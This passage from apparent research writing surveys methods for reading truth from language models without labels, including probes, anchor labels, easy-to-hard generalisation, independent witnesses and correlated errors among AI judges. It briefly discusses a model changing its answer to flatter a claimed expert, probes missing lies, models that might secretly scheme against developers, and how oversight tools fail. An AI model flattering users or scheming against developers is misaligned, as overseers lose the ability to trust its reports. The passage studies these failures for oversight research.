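The early-layer probes were nearly perfect on the statements they were trained on, so a developer could not have told from those results that the probes would label negated statements backwards, calling true ones false and false ones true. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers.

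The counting failure has a different cause. A probe trained on the five-city task reached 0.82, so the activations contained the answer, but along a different direction. In the harder arithmetic tasks, correct and incorrect equations were so mixed together that the model may not have worked out the answers. If it hadn't, no direction could reveal them. The direction also depends on the wording of the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple city facts, the direction that separated true from false became almost perpendicular to the original one.

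*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* reports a similar result. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct, using seven datasets that included trivia, biology and mathematics. Directions from different datasets mostly had a cosine similarity below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Probes trained on six of the datasets did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. Predicting whether an answer will be right differs somewhat from recognising a true statement, and it may depend more on how hard the questions are.

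In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) instead compared possible answers to the same question. They subtracted the average activation for wrong answers from the activation for the right one, and averaged the result over 50 questions. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, using directions found this way to choose an answer gave the right one 72% to 81% of the time in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, compared with only 29% to 40% for choosing the answer to which the model gave the highest probability. But a direction found from school science questions failed on TruthfulQA, although it worked on exam questions in related subjects. In two of the three models compared, the directions for science, biology and TruthfulQA were nearly perpendicular.

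Ying and colleagues argue that ordinary cosine similarity exaggerates such differences because it counts thousands of dimensions in which the activations barely vary. When they weighted each dimension by how much the activations vary along it, similarity explained 98% of the differences in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary measure. This weakens the geometric argument for separate directions, but it doesn't change the fact that some transfers failed.

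Ying and colleagues also found failures when they tested probes on lies instead of plain statements. In one test, the model changed its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In another, they prompted the model to pretend to be dishonest and counted *true* statements as lies, because the user expected false ones. With these labels, a probe for literal truth should score near 0 and a probe for honesty towards the user near 1. Probes trained on plain statements scored about 0.55 on both tests, so in the second they tracked neither literal truth nor honesty towards the user.

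A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on every one of them, and Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists alongside more specialised ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a mixture of specialised directions could produce the same result. Suppose science and history have separate, perpendicular truth directions, and activations for each subject vary only along its own direction. The sum of the two directions then classifies both subjects correctly, although the model has no feature that they share. Azizian and colleagues found that adding up separately trained probes worked about as well as training one probe on all seven datasets. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general direction may be such a mixture, since pushing activations along it slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers, while most of the specialised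 directions increased it.

The two papers therefore agree more than their titles suggest. One direction can fit many topics it was trained on, but it may fail on topics left out of training, which are the ones a developer has no labels for.

### Boundaries that move

Even within a topic, known facts may not determine where a probe draws the line between true and not true among unfamiliar statements. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested this on sixteen models, using invented statements such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". They trained one probe with these statements labelled "not true" and another with them labelled "true", leaving the model and all the real facts unchanged. Relabelling the invented statements reversed up to 40% of the probe's judgements in the least stable domain, word definitions.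 Relabelling statements about well-known fiction instead reversed at most 8.2%.

Nobody would label the Norminsk statement true in practice, so the experiment is a stress test. It still matters for label-free supervision, which is most useful on questions that are new to people and perhaps to the model. On such questions, where the boundary falls may depend on choices that the known facts don't settle.

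Further training can also blur the separation between true and false. In one test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, a probe initially gave true statements an average credence of 0.90 and false ones 0.02. After the model trained on documents claiming that the result of a calculation depends on where it is done, the averages were 0.70 and 0.03, and refitting the probe didn't remove the effect. Training on two other false stories had smaller effects, and training on neutral conversations had almost none. But ordinary mathematics text reduced the gap nearly as much as the false stories did on average, so part of the change may come from training on an unfamiliar kind of text.

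### Truth or human belief

A direction for truth and a direction for human belief give nearly the same answers on statements that people can check, like the two reporters in the vault example. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't distinguish truth from what is "commonly believed". Bao and colleagues expect their probes to capture the overlap between the two.

A theory of how truth directions arise supports this worry. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that false statements tend to appear near other false statements, so a model that detects one falsehood can predict the next more easily. They trained a small transformer on pairs of statements that were either both correct or both random. It memorised the correct facts within about 1,000 training steps, but a direction separating true from false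 appeared only after about 7,500.

As the theory predicts, Llama-3-8B gave the correct end of a sentence 4.55 times less probability after two false sentences than after true ones. The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In a collection of news articles, events labelled "certainly false" appeared together about twice as often as chance would predict. But those labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, which is only indirectly related to whether the article's claims are true.

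In the small transformer's training data, the "true" fact about a subject is the one that appears most often. If most of the text repeated the same mistake, this mechanism would put the mistake at the "true" end of the direction. It could also produce a separate direction for any group of writers who make the same errors, such as the followers of the doctrine in the earlier example.

Ying and colleagues count "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true, and probes trained on real facts transferred well to such fictional statements. Those probes seem to detect agreement with the relevant source, whether it is an atlas or a novel. Dies and colleagues found that familiar fiction also forms its own cluster, so a probe trained with different labels can tell it from fact.

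Misconceptions that experts have already refuted can't settle the matter, because the training text also contains the refutations. A better test needs statements that people got wrong and a model with enough information to get them right. One possible case is a chess endgame. From the nineteenth century, textbooks taught that a king and two bishops could not generally beat a king and knight if the defender reached a certain formation. In 1983, Ken Thompson's exhaustive computer analysis showed that the bishops usually win.

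Researchers could train a language model on the old textbooks and on millions of perfectly played endings, leaving out any text that mentions the discovery. The test would then have three steps:

1. Train a probe on statements about endings that the textbooks judge correctly.
2. Check that the model can win with the two bishops, so that it has learned something the textbooks' authors didn't know.
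3. Apply the probe to the statement that the bishops can usually force a win.

This statement would fall at the "true" end of a direction for truth but at the "false" end of a direction for the authors' beliefs. A further check would be to add more textbooks that repeat the mistake, which should change the statement's position on a belief direction more than on a truth direction.

The result for one ending could be due to chance, so the researchers would need to test many such endings. Even a clear result in favour of truth would apply only to chess endings in one model. A developer who relied on the same direction for medicine or economics would still have to assume that it transfers to questions whose answers nobody can check.

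## Fixing the truth of a few statements

Developers know the answers to some questions, and each known answer rules out every world in which that answer is false. An anchor is a statement whose truth value comes from a source outside the model, such as a measurement or a reference book. A few anchors can settle the truth of many statements if something links them, such as a rule of logic or an assumption about how the model represents truth.

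### How an anchor cuts the coherent set

Suppose the railway line opens this year, so A is true. As shown earlier, a credence of 1 in A puts all the weight on worlds where A is true, which here are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1). The remaining coherent credences form the edge of the tetrahedron between those two corners.

Every anchor works this way. No credence can go above 1 or below 0, so fixing a credence at 1 or 0 leaves only a piece of the coherent set's boundary, which mathematicians call a face:

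| Anchor | Worlds left | Face |
|---|---|---|
| "A and B" is true | (1, 1, 1) | corner |
| "A and B" is false | (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) | triangle |
| A is true | (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1) | edge |
| A is false | (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) | edge |

To use anchors in training, a designer can add to the loss the squared difference between each anchor's credence and its known truth value. The credences with zero loss are then exactly the worlds on the remaining face. If two or more worlds remain, they tie, as all four did before.

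An anchor can also shift the credences in statements that it doesn't settle. In the earlier example, the credences in A, B and "A and B" are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.38. Learning that "A and B" is false removes the world where both are true, which has weight 0.38. Rescaling the other three weights so that they add up to 1 lowers the credence in A to 0.35 and in B to 0.52.

### How many anchors are enough

An anchor, meaning a statement whose truth is fixed, gives at most one bit of information. Picking out the true world from N candidates, whichever one it is, therefore takes at least log₂ N anchors, and sometimes many more.

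Fixing the truth of one statement is enough if the only open question is which end of a truth direction is "true". Vicidomini (2026) proves in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* that such a direction can be estimated from pairs of statements without knowing which statement in each pair is true. The method subtracts one statement's activations from the other's and finds the direction along which these differences are largest overall. Swapping the two statements reverses the sign of their difference, but this doesn't affect the result because the method uses only the products of the difference's entries with each other. The people who write the pairs still have to know that exactly one statement in each is true.

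Fixing the truth of a few statements, called anchors, can show which end of a direction is true, but only if true statements of every kind lie towards the same end. When Vicidomini mixed affirmative and negated statements, the leading direction had true affirmative statements towards one end and true negated ones towards the other. An affirmative anchor would therefore get the negated statements backwards. Even a suitable direction misclassifies some statements, so using a single anchor is risky. If a probe separates true from false with 80% accuracy, one randomly chosen anchor picks the wrong end 20% of the time. A majority vote among 11 independent anchors does so about 1% of the time.

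At the other extreme, n logically independent propositions need n anchors. Any proposition without an anchor could be true or false without breaking a rule, so n − 1 anchors still leave two possible worlds. Allowing some errors reduces the number of anchors only slightly. Guessing gets half of the unanchored propositions right on average, so 95% accuracy requires anchors for 90% of the propositions.

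Most practical cases lie in between, because a designer assumes that the true labelling belongs to some limited set of N candidates, such as those a linear probe can produce. Suppose someone draws m questions at random from the list, finds their answers, and keeps any candidate that gets all of them right. A candidate that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of the list passes one such check with probability below 1 − ε, and all m with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most N bad candidates, so the chance that any of them passes is below N e^(−εm). To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to have

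m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Apart from a constant and the δ term, this is log₂ N divided by the tolerated error. Qiu and colleagues' bound similarly replaces log₂ N with the number of bits needed to describe the answers using a pretrained model.

If we know the line for each of ten topics but not which end of it is "true", the number of candidates N is 2^10, or 1,024. With ε and δ both at 0.05, 199 random anchors are enough. For a linear probe in 100 dimensions and a list of 100,000 statements, Cover's theorem gives about 2^1,127 candidates, which require about 15,700 anchors. In 4,096 dimensions, the formula gives about 342,000 anchors, more than the number of statements in the list. These are worst-case guarantees, and real probes often need far fewer labels.

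### Choosing what to anchor

The guarantee assumes random anchors, but well-chosen anchors can settle many more statements. Consider 1,000 statements of the form "this bridge can carry x tonnes", with x running from 1 to 1,000. A bridge that can carry one load can carry any lighter one, so there are only 1,001 worlds. Testing 500 tonnes settles about half the statements whatever the result, and testing the middle of the remaining range each time finds the limit in at most ten tests. Ten random tests would leave about 170 statements unsettled on average.

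In other cases, each available anchor may rule out very little. If exactly one of 1,024 suspects committed a crime, ten bits are enough to identify the culprit. But detectives who can only check suspects one at a time may need 1,023 checks, because clearing a suspect rules out just one possible world. They could finish in ten checks if they could check groups, such as by asking whether the culprit was among the 512 suspects in one building.

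The direction of a logical link also matters. Given the rule that birds are animals, someone who learns that an albatross is a bird can conclude that it is an animal, but someone who learns only that it is an animal can't tell whether it is a bird.

In reinforcement learning, a correct label is worth most where the model would otherwise learn the wrong thing. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, measure this by comparing the training signals that a majority vote and the correct answer would give. Take eight responses to a problem, scored with GRPO as described earlier:

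- If the majority is right, the two signals are identical and the label adds nothing.
- If seven responses agree on a wrong answer and none is correct, the distance between the signals is 2.8.
- If seven agree on a wrong answer and the eighth is correct, the distance is 5.7, because every response gets the opposite signal.

The measure itself requires the correct answer, so Wang and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict it. Their full method, CARE, buys labels for the problems with the highest predicted values, uses majority votes where they look reliable, and discards the rest. These are the average scores of Qwen3-8B-Base on six mathematics tests:

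| Training | Share of problems labelled | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 25.4% |
| Majority vote only | 0% | 36.5% |
| Random labels, votes elsewhere | 20% | 35.5% |
| Most valuable labels, votes elsewhere | 20% | 39.5% |
| CARE | 20% | 43.6% |
| Correct answers | 100% | 44.6% |

Here "random labels" means correct answers for randomly chosen problems. They did not help, because the wrong votes on the other problems still drove training towards collapse. Choosing the labels by their true value helped, but CARE did better still, even though it had to predict that value. Much of CARE's advantage therefore probably comes from discarding doubtful votes. Training on the random labels alone also worked better than adding votes for the other 80% of problems, which is consistent with this explanation.

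*TraPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses labelled problems to decide which majority answers to trust on unlabelled ones. During training, it tracks how often the model's responses match the correct answer on labelled problems and the majority answer on unlabelled ones. It keeps the unlabelled problems whose match rates change in a similar way to those of the labelled problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 39.4% when trained on 1,000 labelled problems alone, compared with 38.3% for the best label-free method, which used 45,000 problems. Adding 3,000 unlabelled problems without selection raised the score by 0.6 points, while adding the selected ones raised it by 3.2 points.

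### Known facts combined with rules

In a coherent set of beliefs, fixing the truth of one statement also fixes whatever follows from it. But a neural network can learn a fact without learning its consequences, so researchers have tried training on facts and rules together.

In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) penalise a model according to the probability that its beliefs break a rule. Suppose the rule is "if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal", and the model assigns probability 0.9 to "flower" and 0.5 to "mortal". If we treat the two as independent, the rule holds with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. The model could raise this to 0.95 by lowering its credence in "flower" to 0.1, but it would then be giving up a true belief. An anchor prevents this by fixing "flower" as true, so that the only permitted combination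 is that both statements are true. That combination has probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which the model can raise only by increasing its credence in at least one of the statements.

Calanzone and colleagues trained Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters, on facts about seven kinds of thing and tested it on 85. The training facts all appeared in the "if" part of some rule. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are high only if a model recognises most true statements and accepts few false ones:

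| Training | Facts in an "if" part | Facts only in a "then" part | Share of rules obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Facts only | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.72 |
| Facts and rules | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

About 90% of the facts were false, so the model trained on facts alone learned to label almost everything false. The anchors' influence spread to conclusions that weren't labelled in training, although the model already got most of those right. When training included 75% of the labelled facts, ordinary training without rules did as well.

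A second experiment shows that a model can be accurate about the facts people ask about while being badly incoherent, and that repairing the incoherence can reduce accuracy. Calanzone and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on facts and implications, which raised its F1 score for facts from 0.27 to 0.98. But the model gave a statement and its negation opposite answers only 1% of the time. Adding rules for negation raised that figure to 82% and lowered the F1 score for facts to 0.75.

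In deductive closure training, an earlier method, the model itself generates the related statements. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, prompt the model for statements that follow from a seed statement or contradict it. The model also estimates how likely each statement is to be true. The method then finds the most probable assignment of truth values consistent with these implications and contradictions, and trains the model on it. If the seed comes from a trusted source, it stays fixed as true, so statements it implies count as true and statements that contradict it count as false.

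On a set of everyday factual claims, Llama-2-7B reached 71.7% accuracy with prompting and 77.2% with ordinary training on 20 labelled claims. The method reached 80.6% starting from the same 20 claims, 83.5% from seeds the model wrote itself, and 84.9% from both. Most of the improvement therefore needed no new labels, perhaps because the model's own seeds produced 586 training statements and the labelled claims only 40. The model already knew a lot about such claims, and this prior knowledge played a large part in determining which ones it judged true.

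If the fixed statements are false, their consequences spread in the same way as those of true ones. In another test, Akyürek and colleagues taught the model false facts and asked questions that depended on them. With 1,000 such facts, the model answered 4.1% of these questions as the false facts required after ordinary training, and 15.4% with their method. They warn that someone could use the method to produce consistent misinformation. Calanzone and colleagues likewise assume that the rules they supply are correct.

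Training can also extend a label to similar examples. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) address the reasoning shortcuts discussed earlier, in which a network gets sums right while misreading the digits. They label one image of each digit and train the network to place other images near the labelled example they resemble. This raised the F1 score for reading digits from 0.04 to 0.96. An ordinary network reached 0.55 after first training on the same labelled images and more than 150 altered copies.

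The method depends on a labelled example of every concept. On a task with coloured shapes, the score fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one concept had no labelled example and to 0.42 when two had none. On real driving scenes, labels for 126 images raised the score only from 0.08 to 0.16. One label per concept is enough when examples of the concept look alike, as handwritten 7s do, but red lights in traffic vary much more.

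### A test of easy labels and label-free methods

In the experiments so far, the labels and the test questions were of broadly similar kinds. Canavan and colleagues studied the harder case in which labels exist only for much easier questions. They compared three approaches:

- label-free methods, including contrast-consistent search, principal component analysis and bootstrapping
- a probe trained on Marks and Tegmark's labelled number comparisons, then applied to the hard task
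- mixtures, such as a probe that minimises the contrast-consistent loss on the hard questions and its errors on the easy ones together

Canavan and colleagues also tried ensembles, which add up the scores of 128 or 256 probes. They weighted each probe either by whether it agreed with the others or by how well it did on the number comparisons. For the label-free probes, they used correct labels to choose which end of each probe meant "true". This gave each probe one bit of information from the labels, so swapped ends can't explain the failures below.

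The model had to choose which of two solutions to a school mathematics problem was correct. When the prompt mentioned a professor who had given one of the two answers, chosen at random, most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy compared with the unmodified problems. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when one solution had extra punctuation instead, and within 2 points when one was in a different tense. Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the professor is the most salient of these three distracting features. Cluster normalisation, the repair that Laurito and colleagues proposed, made little difference.

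The fact-checking test mentioned earlier, on the LIAR dataset, needed no artificial features. When the prompt asked for factual correctness, only ensembles of principal components avoided following political leaning instead. But when the prompt asked which online comments were sexually explicit, those ensembles and nearly all the other methods followed toxicity about as closely as explicitness, or more closely. Only bootstrapping, which had failed on LIAR, avoided this error.

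The labelled number comparisons could not have prevented these mistakes. None of them involves a professor or politician, so a probe can give any weight to such features and still get every comparison right. Geometrically, fixing these easy anchors leaves a face that still contains the worlds in which the professor is always right.

Contrast-consistent search and principal component analysis did much worse when all the mathematics solutions in the training set were correct. This is expected, because normalisation should then remove the difference between true and false. The same should happen when all the solutions are wrong, but both methods then did as well as with balanced data or better. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it.

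A more realistic test used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a malicious program. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, no method trained on them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The probe trained on number comparisons reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, because it was not trained on the unbalanced data, but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter version.

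**Questions without a correct answer.** The last test mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgements, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give the value judgements intermediate scores. Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the total variation in scores came from the mathematics. This share is 100% if every value judgement gets the same intermediate score, and 50% if scores for the two kinds of statement have the same distribution. Every method without correct labels for the task stayed below 60%, including some that were good at the mathematics. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a shorter account of the study, adds that bootstrapping ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct.

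Ensembles and mixtures sometimes did better than the older methods, but none did well on all three challenges. The study is a limited test of easy labels because its easy task was very different from the hard ones and it used only probes and prompts. Adding other simple datasets to the number comparisons gave similar results in a preliminary test. The researchers didn't test training the whole model on easy questions, which is how others usually try to get models to generalize to hard ones.

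### Beliefs that pass every check

Anchors usually come from people, which limits what they can rule out. In the world of human belief, every statement has the truth value that well-informed people would give it. If those people supply the anchors, this world always fits them, because each anchor is one of those truth values. The true world fits only if those people made no mistakes. Adding more anchors of this kind can therefore rule out the true world but never the world of human belief. For the same reason, more training cases don't expose the human simulator in the vault example.

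Treating every label as certain is risky, even when the labelling is careful. If each label has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that 100 labels are all right is 37%. In the other 63% of cases, fixing them all would exclude the true world. A designer can avoid this by penalizing contradictions of a label instead of forbidding them, so that a few wrong labels don't exclude the true world. This doesn't help with mistakes that nearly everyone makes, because the world as people believe it to be still gets no penalty.

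Fixing the truth of a few statements also logically settles those that follow from them, but no others. People could in principle have derived these themselves from the checked facts and accepted rules, perhaps with a computer's help.

An anchor separates truth from human belief only where the two differ and something other than opinion settles the question. Suppose experts forecast in January that a railway line will open this year, and by the end of December it hasn't. A set of answers that copied their forecast fails this check, while one that tracked the state of the line's tunnels may pass. Such anchors are valuable, but they exist only for questions that events or calculations eventually settle.

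### From easy questions to hard ones

The usual reply is that anchors don't have to cover the hard questions. In easy-to-hard generalisation, developers train a model on questions that people can check and rely on it to apply the same skill to questions they can't. The formula for random anchors doesn't apply here, because the anchors come only from the easy part of the list. A labelling that is right about every easy question and wrong about every hard one would pass every easy check. Whether the reply holds therefore depends on what networks tend to learn, which researchers can study by experiment.

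Early results were encouraging. In 2024, Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy questions did almost as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. The same year, Sun and colleagues found that a reward model trained on easy problems could supervise training on harder ones.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) reached a less hopeful conclusion in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They used the results of thousands of language models to estimate how hard the questions in six benchmarks are for such models. They then split each benchmark into ten groups by difficulty, trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine. Models improved most on groups similar in difficulty to the one they were trained on. The improvement shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and when the gap was large, models sometimes did worse than before training.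 On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style benchmark, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest group improved on nearby groups but not reliably on the harder half.

Part of the disagreement is about the meaning of "hard". Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, mostly correlated only weakly with difficulty for models. They take this as a reason to doubt earlier studies, whose "easy" and "hard" sets may have overlapped in difficulty for models. The finding is partly encouraging for anchors, because if many questions that people find easy are hard for models, people can supply labels across much of the models' range of difficulty. The experiments also trained on small sets of questions, sometimes little more than 100, so they may underestimate what a larger set of easy questions could teach.

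More recent work tries to narrow the gap in stages. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) first trains a model on a few labelled easy problems. The model then labels harder problems itself, and these are added to the training data gradually, sorted by the model's uncertainty. Each stage stays close to the one before, which fits the pattern Kordi and colleagues found. But only the first stage has anchors, and a confident mistake at one stage becomes training data for the next. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) studies training on even easier problems, which the model has already mastered and where correctness alone gives it little left to learn.

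The best recent evidence for the reply may be the malicious-command test, in which labels for number comparisons carried over to a very different task. But this did not work with a smaller model, and the same kind of probe failed on political statements. A developer without correct answers for the hard task could not have told the success from the failures.

Another weakness of benchmarks for easy-to-hard generalisation is that people already know the answers to the hard questions, so a model that had learned what experts believe would score as well as one that had learned what is true. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a related doubt about "fuzzy" tasks, such as research judgements that are hard to check. Models already do well on some fuzzy tasks, including writing, but the paper attributes this mainly to feedback from people or AI systems on similar tasks, rather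 than to skills carried over from tasks with checkable answers. That explanation gives no reason to expect the same success where human feedback is unreliable.

In one of the paper's examples, the labels come from experimental results instead of human opinion. Developers could train a model to predict the results of alignment experiments, then ask it whether another model will scheme (secretly work against its developers) once it is in use. Some results would surprise researchers, so a model that copied their beliefs would predict less accurately. Developers would still have to assume that skill at predicting experiments carries over to predicting what a model does outside them.

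## Independent sources that are right more often than wrong

Anchors require someone to know some of the answers. Agreement between sources might provide evidence without anchors, since people often come to trust a surprising claim after several strangers make it separately. This works only if the sources rarely share mistakes. Consistency within a single source is not enough, because a liar can also tell a consistent story.

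### Lewis's witnesses

Philosophers known as coherentists hold that a belief is justified by how well it fits with other beliefs. They require more than de Finetti's condition because they want beliefs to make each other more probable, so "mutual support" is a clearer name for what they call coherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes an old objection that any system of beliefs that fits together well could be contradicted by another that fits together equally well. Olsson's *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (2002) adds that a good novel may fit together better than reality does.

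In 1946, the American philosopher C. I. Lewis described a case where agreement does indicate truth. Several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story. There are a huge number of false stories they could have told, so they are unlikely to tell the same one by chance. Lewis thought that each witness still needed a little initial credibility. Laurence BonJour, a leading coherentist, replied in 1985 that independence was enough.

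A robbery with ten equally likely suspects shows who was right. Suppose each witness names the culprit with probability 0.3 and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. A witness then names John with probability 0.3 if he is guilty and 0.078 if he is innocent. Each report against him multiplies the odds of his guilt by 0.3/0.078, or about 3.9. The table also gives the results for witnesses who guess, and for witnesses who do worse than guessing:

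| Witnesses, all naming John | Each right 30% of the time | Each right 10% (guessing) | Each right 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 62% | 10% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 86% | 10% | 1.2% |

Three witnesses who are usually wrong can make John's guilt quite probable, as Lewis said. But if they are guessing, all three will name John one time in a thousand whether or not he did it, so their agreement is not evidence against him. If they do worse than guessing, their agreement is evidence that he is innocent. Michael Huemer proved in 1997 that agreement between independent witnesses provides no evidence if each witness's report provides none on its own, and Olsson extended the proof to witnesses who report different facts.

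Multiplying the odds also assumes conditional independence, which means that once we know whether John is guilty, one witness's report gives no further information about what another will say. If the second and third witnesses only repeat the first, the probability stays at 30%. Olsson notes that if one witness slightly influences another, the effect is weaker but does not disappear.

BonJour gradually moved away from his position. Huemer later rejected his own proof because he thinks it defines independence wrongly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, agreement can raise the probability that a claim is true under Huemer's new conditions, but he hasn't shown that it must.

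Even when witnesses are credible and independent, the story whose parts support each other better is not always the more probable one. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved this in 2003 with two sets of three statements. One set is more probable if the sources are fairly unreliable, and the other is more probable if they are more reliable. So no measure that looks only at how well the statements fit together can always rank the two sets correctly. Olsson later proved a similar result for two witnesses who say the same thing. Agreement between credible, independent witnesses still makes what they say more probable, but how much more depends on how reliable they are.

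### Accuracy without an answer key

Statisticians can estimate each source's reliability from the answers alone. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to do this for people who fill in medical records, even when nobody knows the correct entries. In their model, now called the Dawid–Skene model, each source has its own error rates, and the sources' errors are independent given the true answer.

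Suppose three sources answer many yes-or-no questions with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, whichever answer is correct. The first two are both right 72% of the time and both wrong 2% of the time, so they agree 74% of the time and disagree 26% of the time. If "yes" and "no" are correct equally often, the difference between these rates, 0.48, is also the correlation between their answers. For accuracies a and b, the difference equals (2a − 1)(2b − 1), so the correlation is 0.32 for the first and third sources and 0.24 for the second and third.

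Anyone can calculate these three numbers without knowing a single correct answer. Write x, y and z for the three values of 2a − 1. Then xy = 0.48, xz = 0.32 and yz = 0.24, so

x² = (xy)(xz)/(yz) = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

If x is 0.8, then y is 0.6 and z is 0.4, which gives the original accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. But x could also be −0.8, which gives accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and reverses every correct answer. When all three sources agree, they are right 98.8% of the time in the first solution but only 1.2% of the time in the second.

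The method needs at least three sources, because two give only one correlation for two unknown accuracies. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) extends it to any larger number and to sources whose error rates depend on whether the true answer is "yes" or "no". The paper proves that the error of its estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of questions. To rule out the second solution, it still has to assume that more than half of the sources beat chance.

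Assuming that the sources are right more often than wrong supplies one bit of information, just as a label did when it showed which end of a truth direction was "true". Knowing how common each answer is can supply the same bit. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease. A test that is 90% accurate on both ill and healthy patients is positive for 18% of all patients, while a test that is 10% accurate on both is positive for 82%, so a doctor who knows that the disease is rare can tell which test is backwards.

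### Paying people to predict each other

Economists face a similar problem when they pay for opinions that nobody can check. Suppose two diners eat at the same restaurant, and each has an even chance of a good meal. The probability that one has a good meal is 0.8 if the other does and 0.2 if the other doesn't.

*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) describes peer prediction as a method in which the organiser converts each person's report into a prediction of the other person's report, then pays for that prediction using a proper scoring rule. For example, if a diner reports a good meal, the organiser treats this as a 0.8 probability that the other diner will also report one. If the diner reports a bad meal, the probability is 0.2. If the payment is 1 minus the Brier penalty and the other diner is honest, someone who had a good meal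 earns 0.84 on average for saying so and 0.48 for lying.

Each diner therefore does best by being honest if the other is honest, but both can earn as much or more by being dishonest. If both swap "good" and "bad", each still earns 0.84. If both say "good" whatever they ate, each earns 0.96.

Later schemes remove the reward for always giving the same answer. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) analyses one that scores reports by their agreement on the same question minus their agreement on different questions. Honest diners would score 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and diners who always say "good" would score 1 − 1 = 0. But diners who swap the two words would also score 0.3.

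Better design does not remove this last possibility. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that, in a large class of schemes that have no information about how common each experience is, honesty can never earn a higher reward than certain swaps of this kind. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) likewise concludes that distinguishing swapped answers from honest ones requires extra information of that kind. Strangers would find it hard to coordinate on a swap, but language models that learned from the same text can share a mistake without coordinating.

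### How often language models share mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to exam questions with one correct option and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. For 349 models on another set of questions, most with ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

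Some wrong options are plausible enough that even models with nothing in common would choose them, so shared training may not explain all the shared errors. The method above fails whatever the cause, because it needs errors to be independent. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more errors, even when they come from different companies and have different architectures. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same using a measure that subtracts the agreement models of a given accuracy would reach by chance.

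Two studies from 2026 measured how much this matters when models act as judges, for example by choosing the better of two responses. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their average error rate varies as much as that of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested models from seven families, and Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared several panels:

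| Panel | Study | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine judges from seven families | Kohli | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Ten judges built from five small open models | Hossain and colleagues | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier models and five small open ones | Hossain and colleagues | 0.19 | 3.8 |

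At a correlation of 0.39, any number of judges would be worth at most about 2.6 independent ones (1/0.39). The three models in the third row were 91% to 93% accurate, but pairs of them made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding weaker models to a panel of strong ones made it more diverse but not always more accurate. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone.

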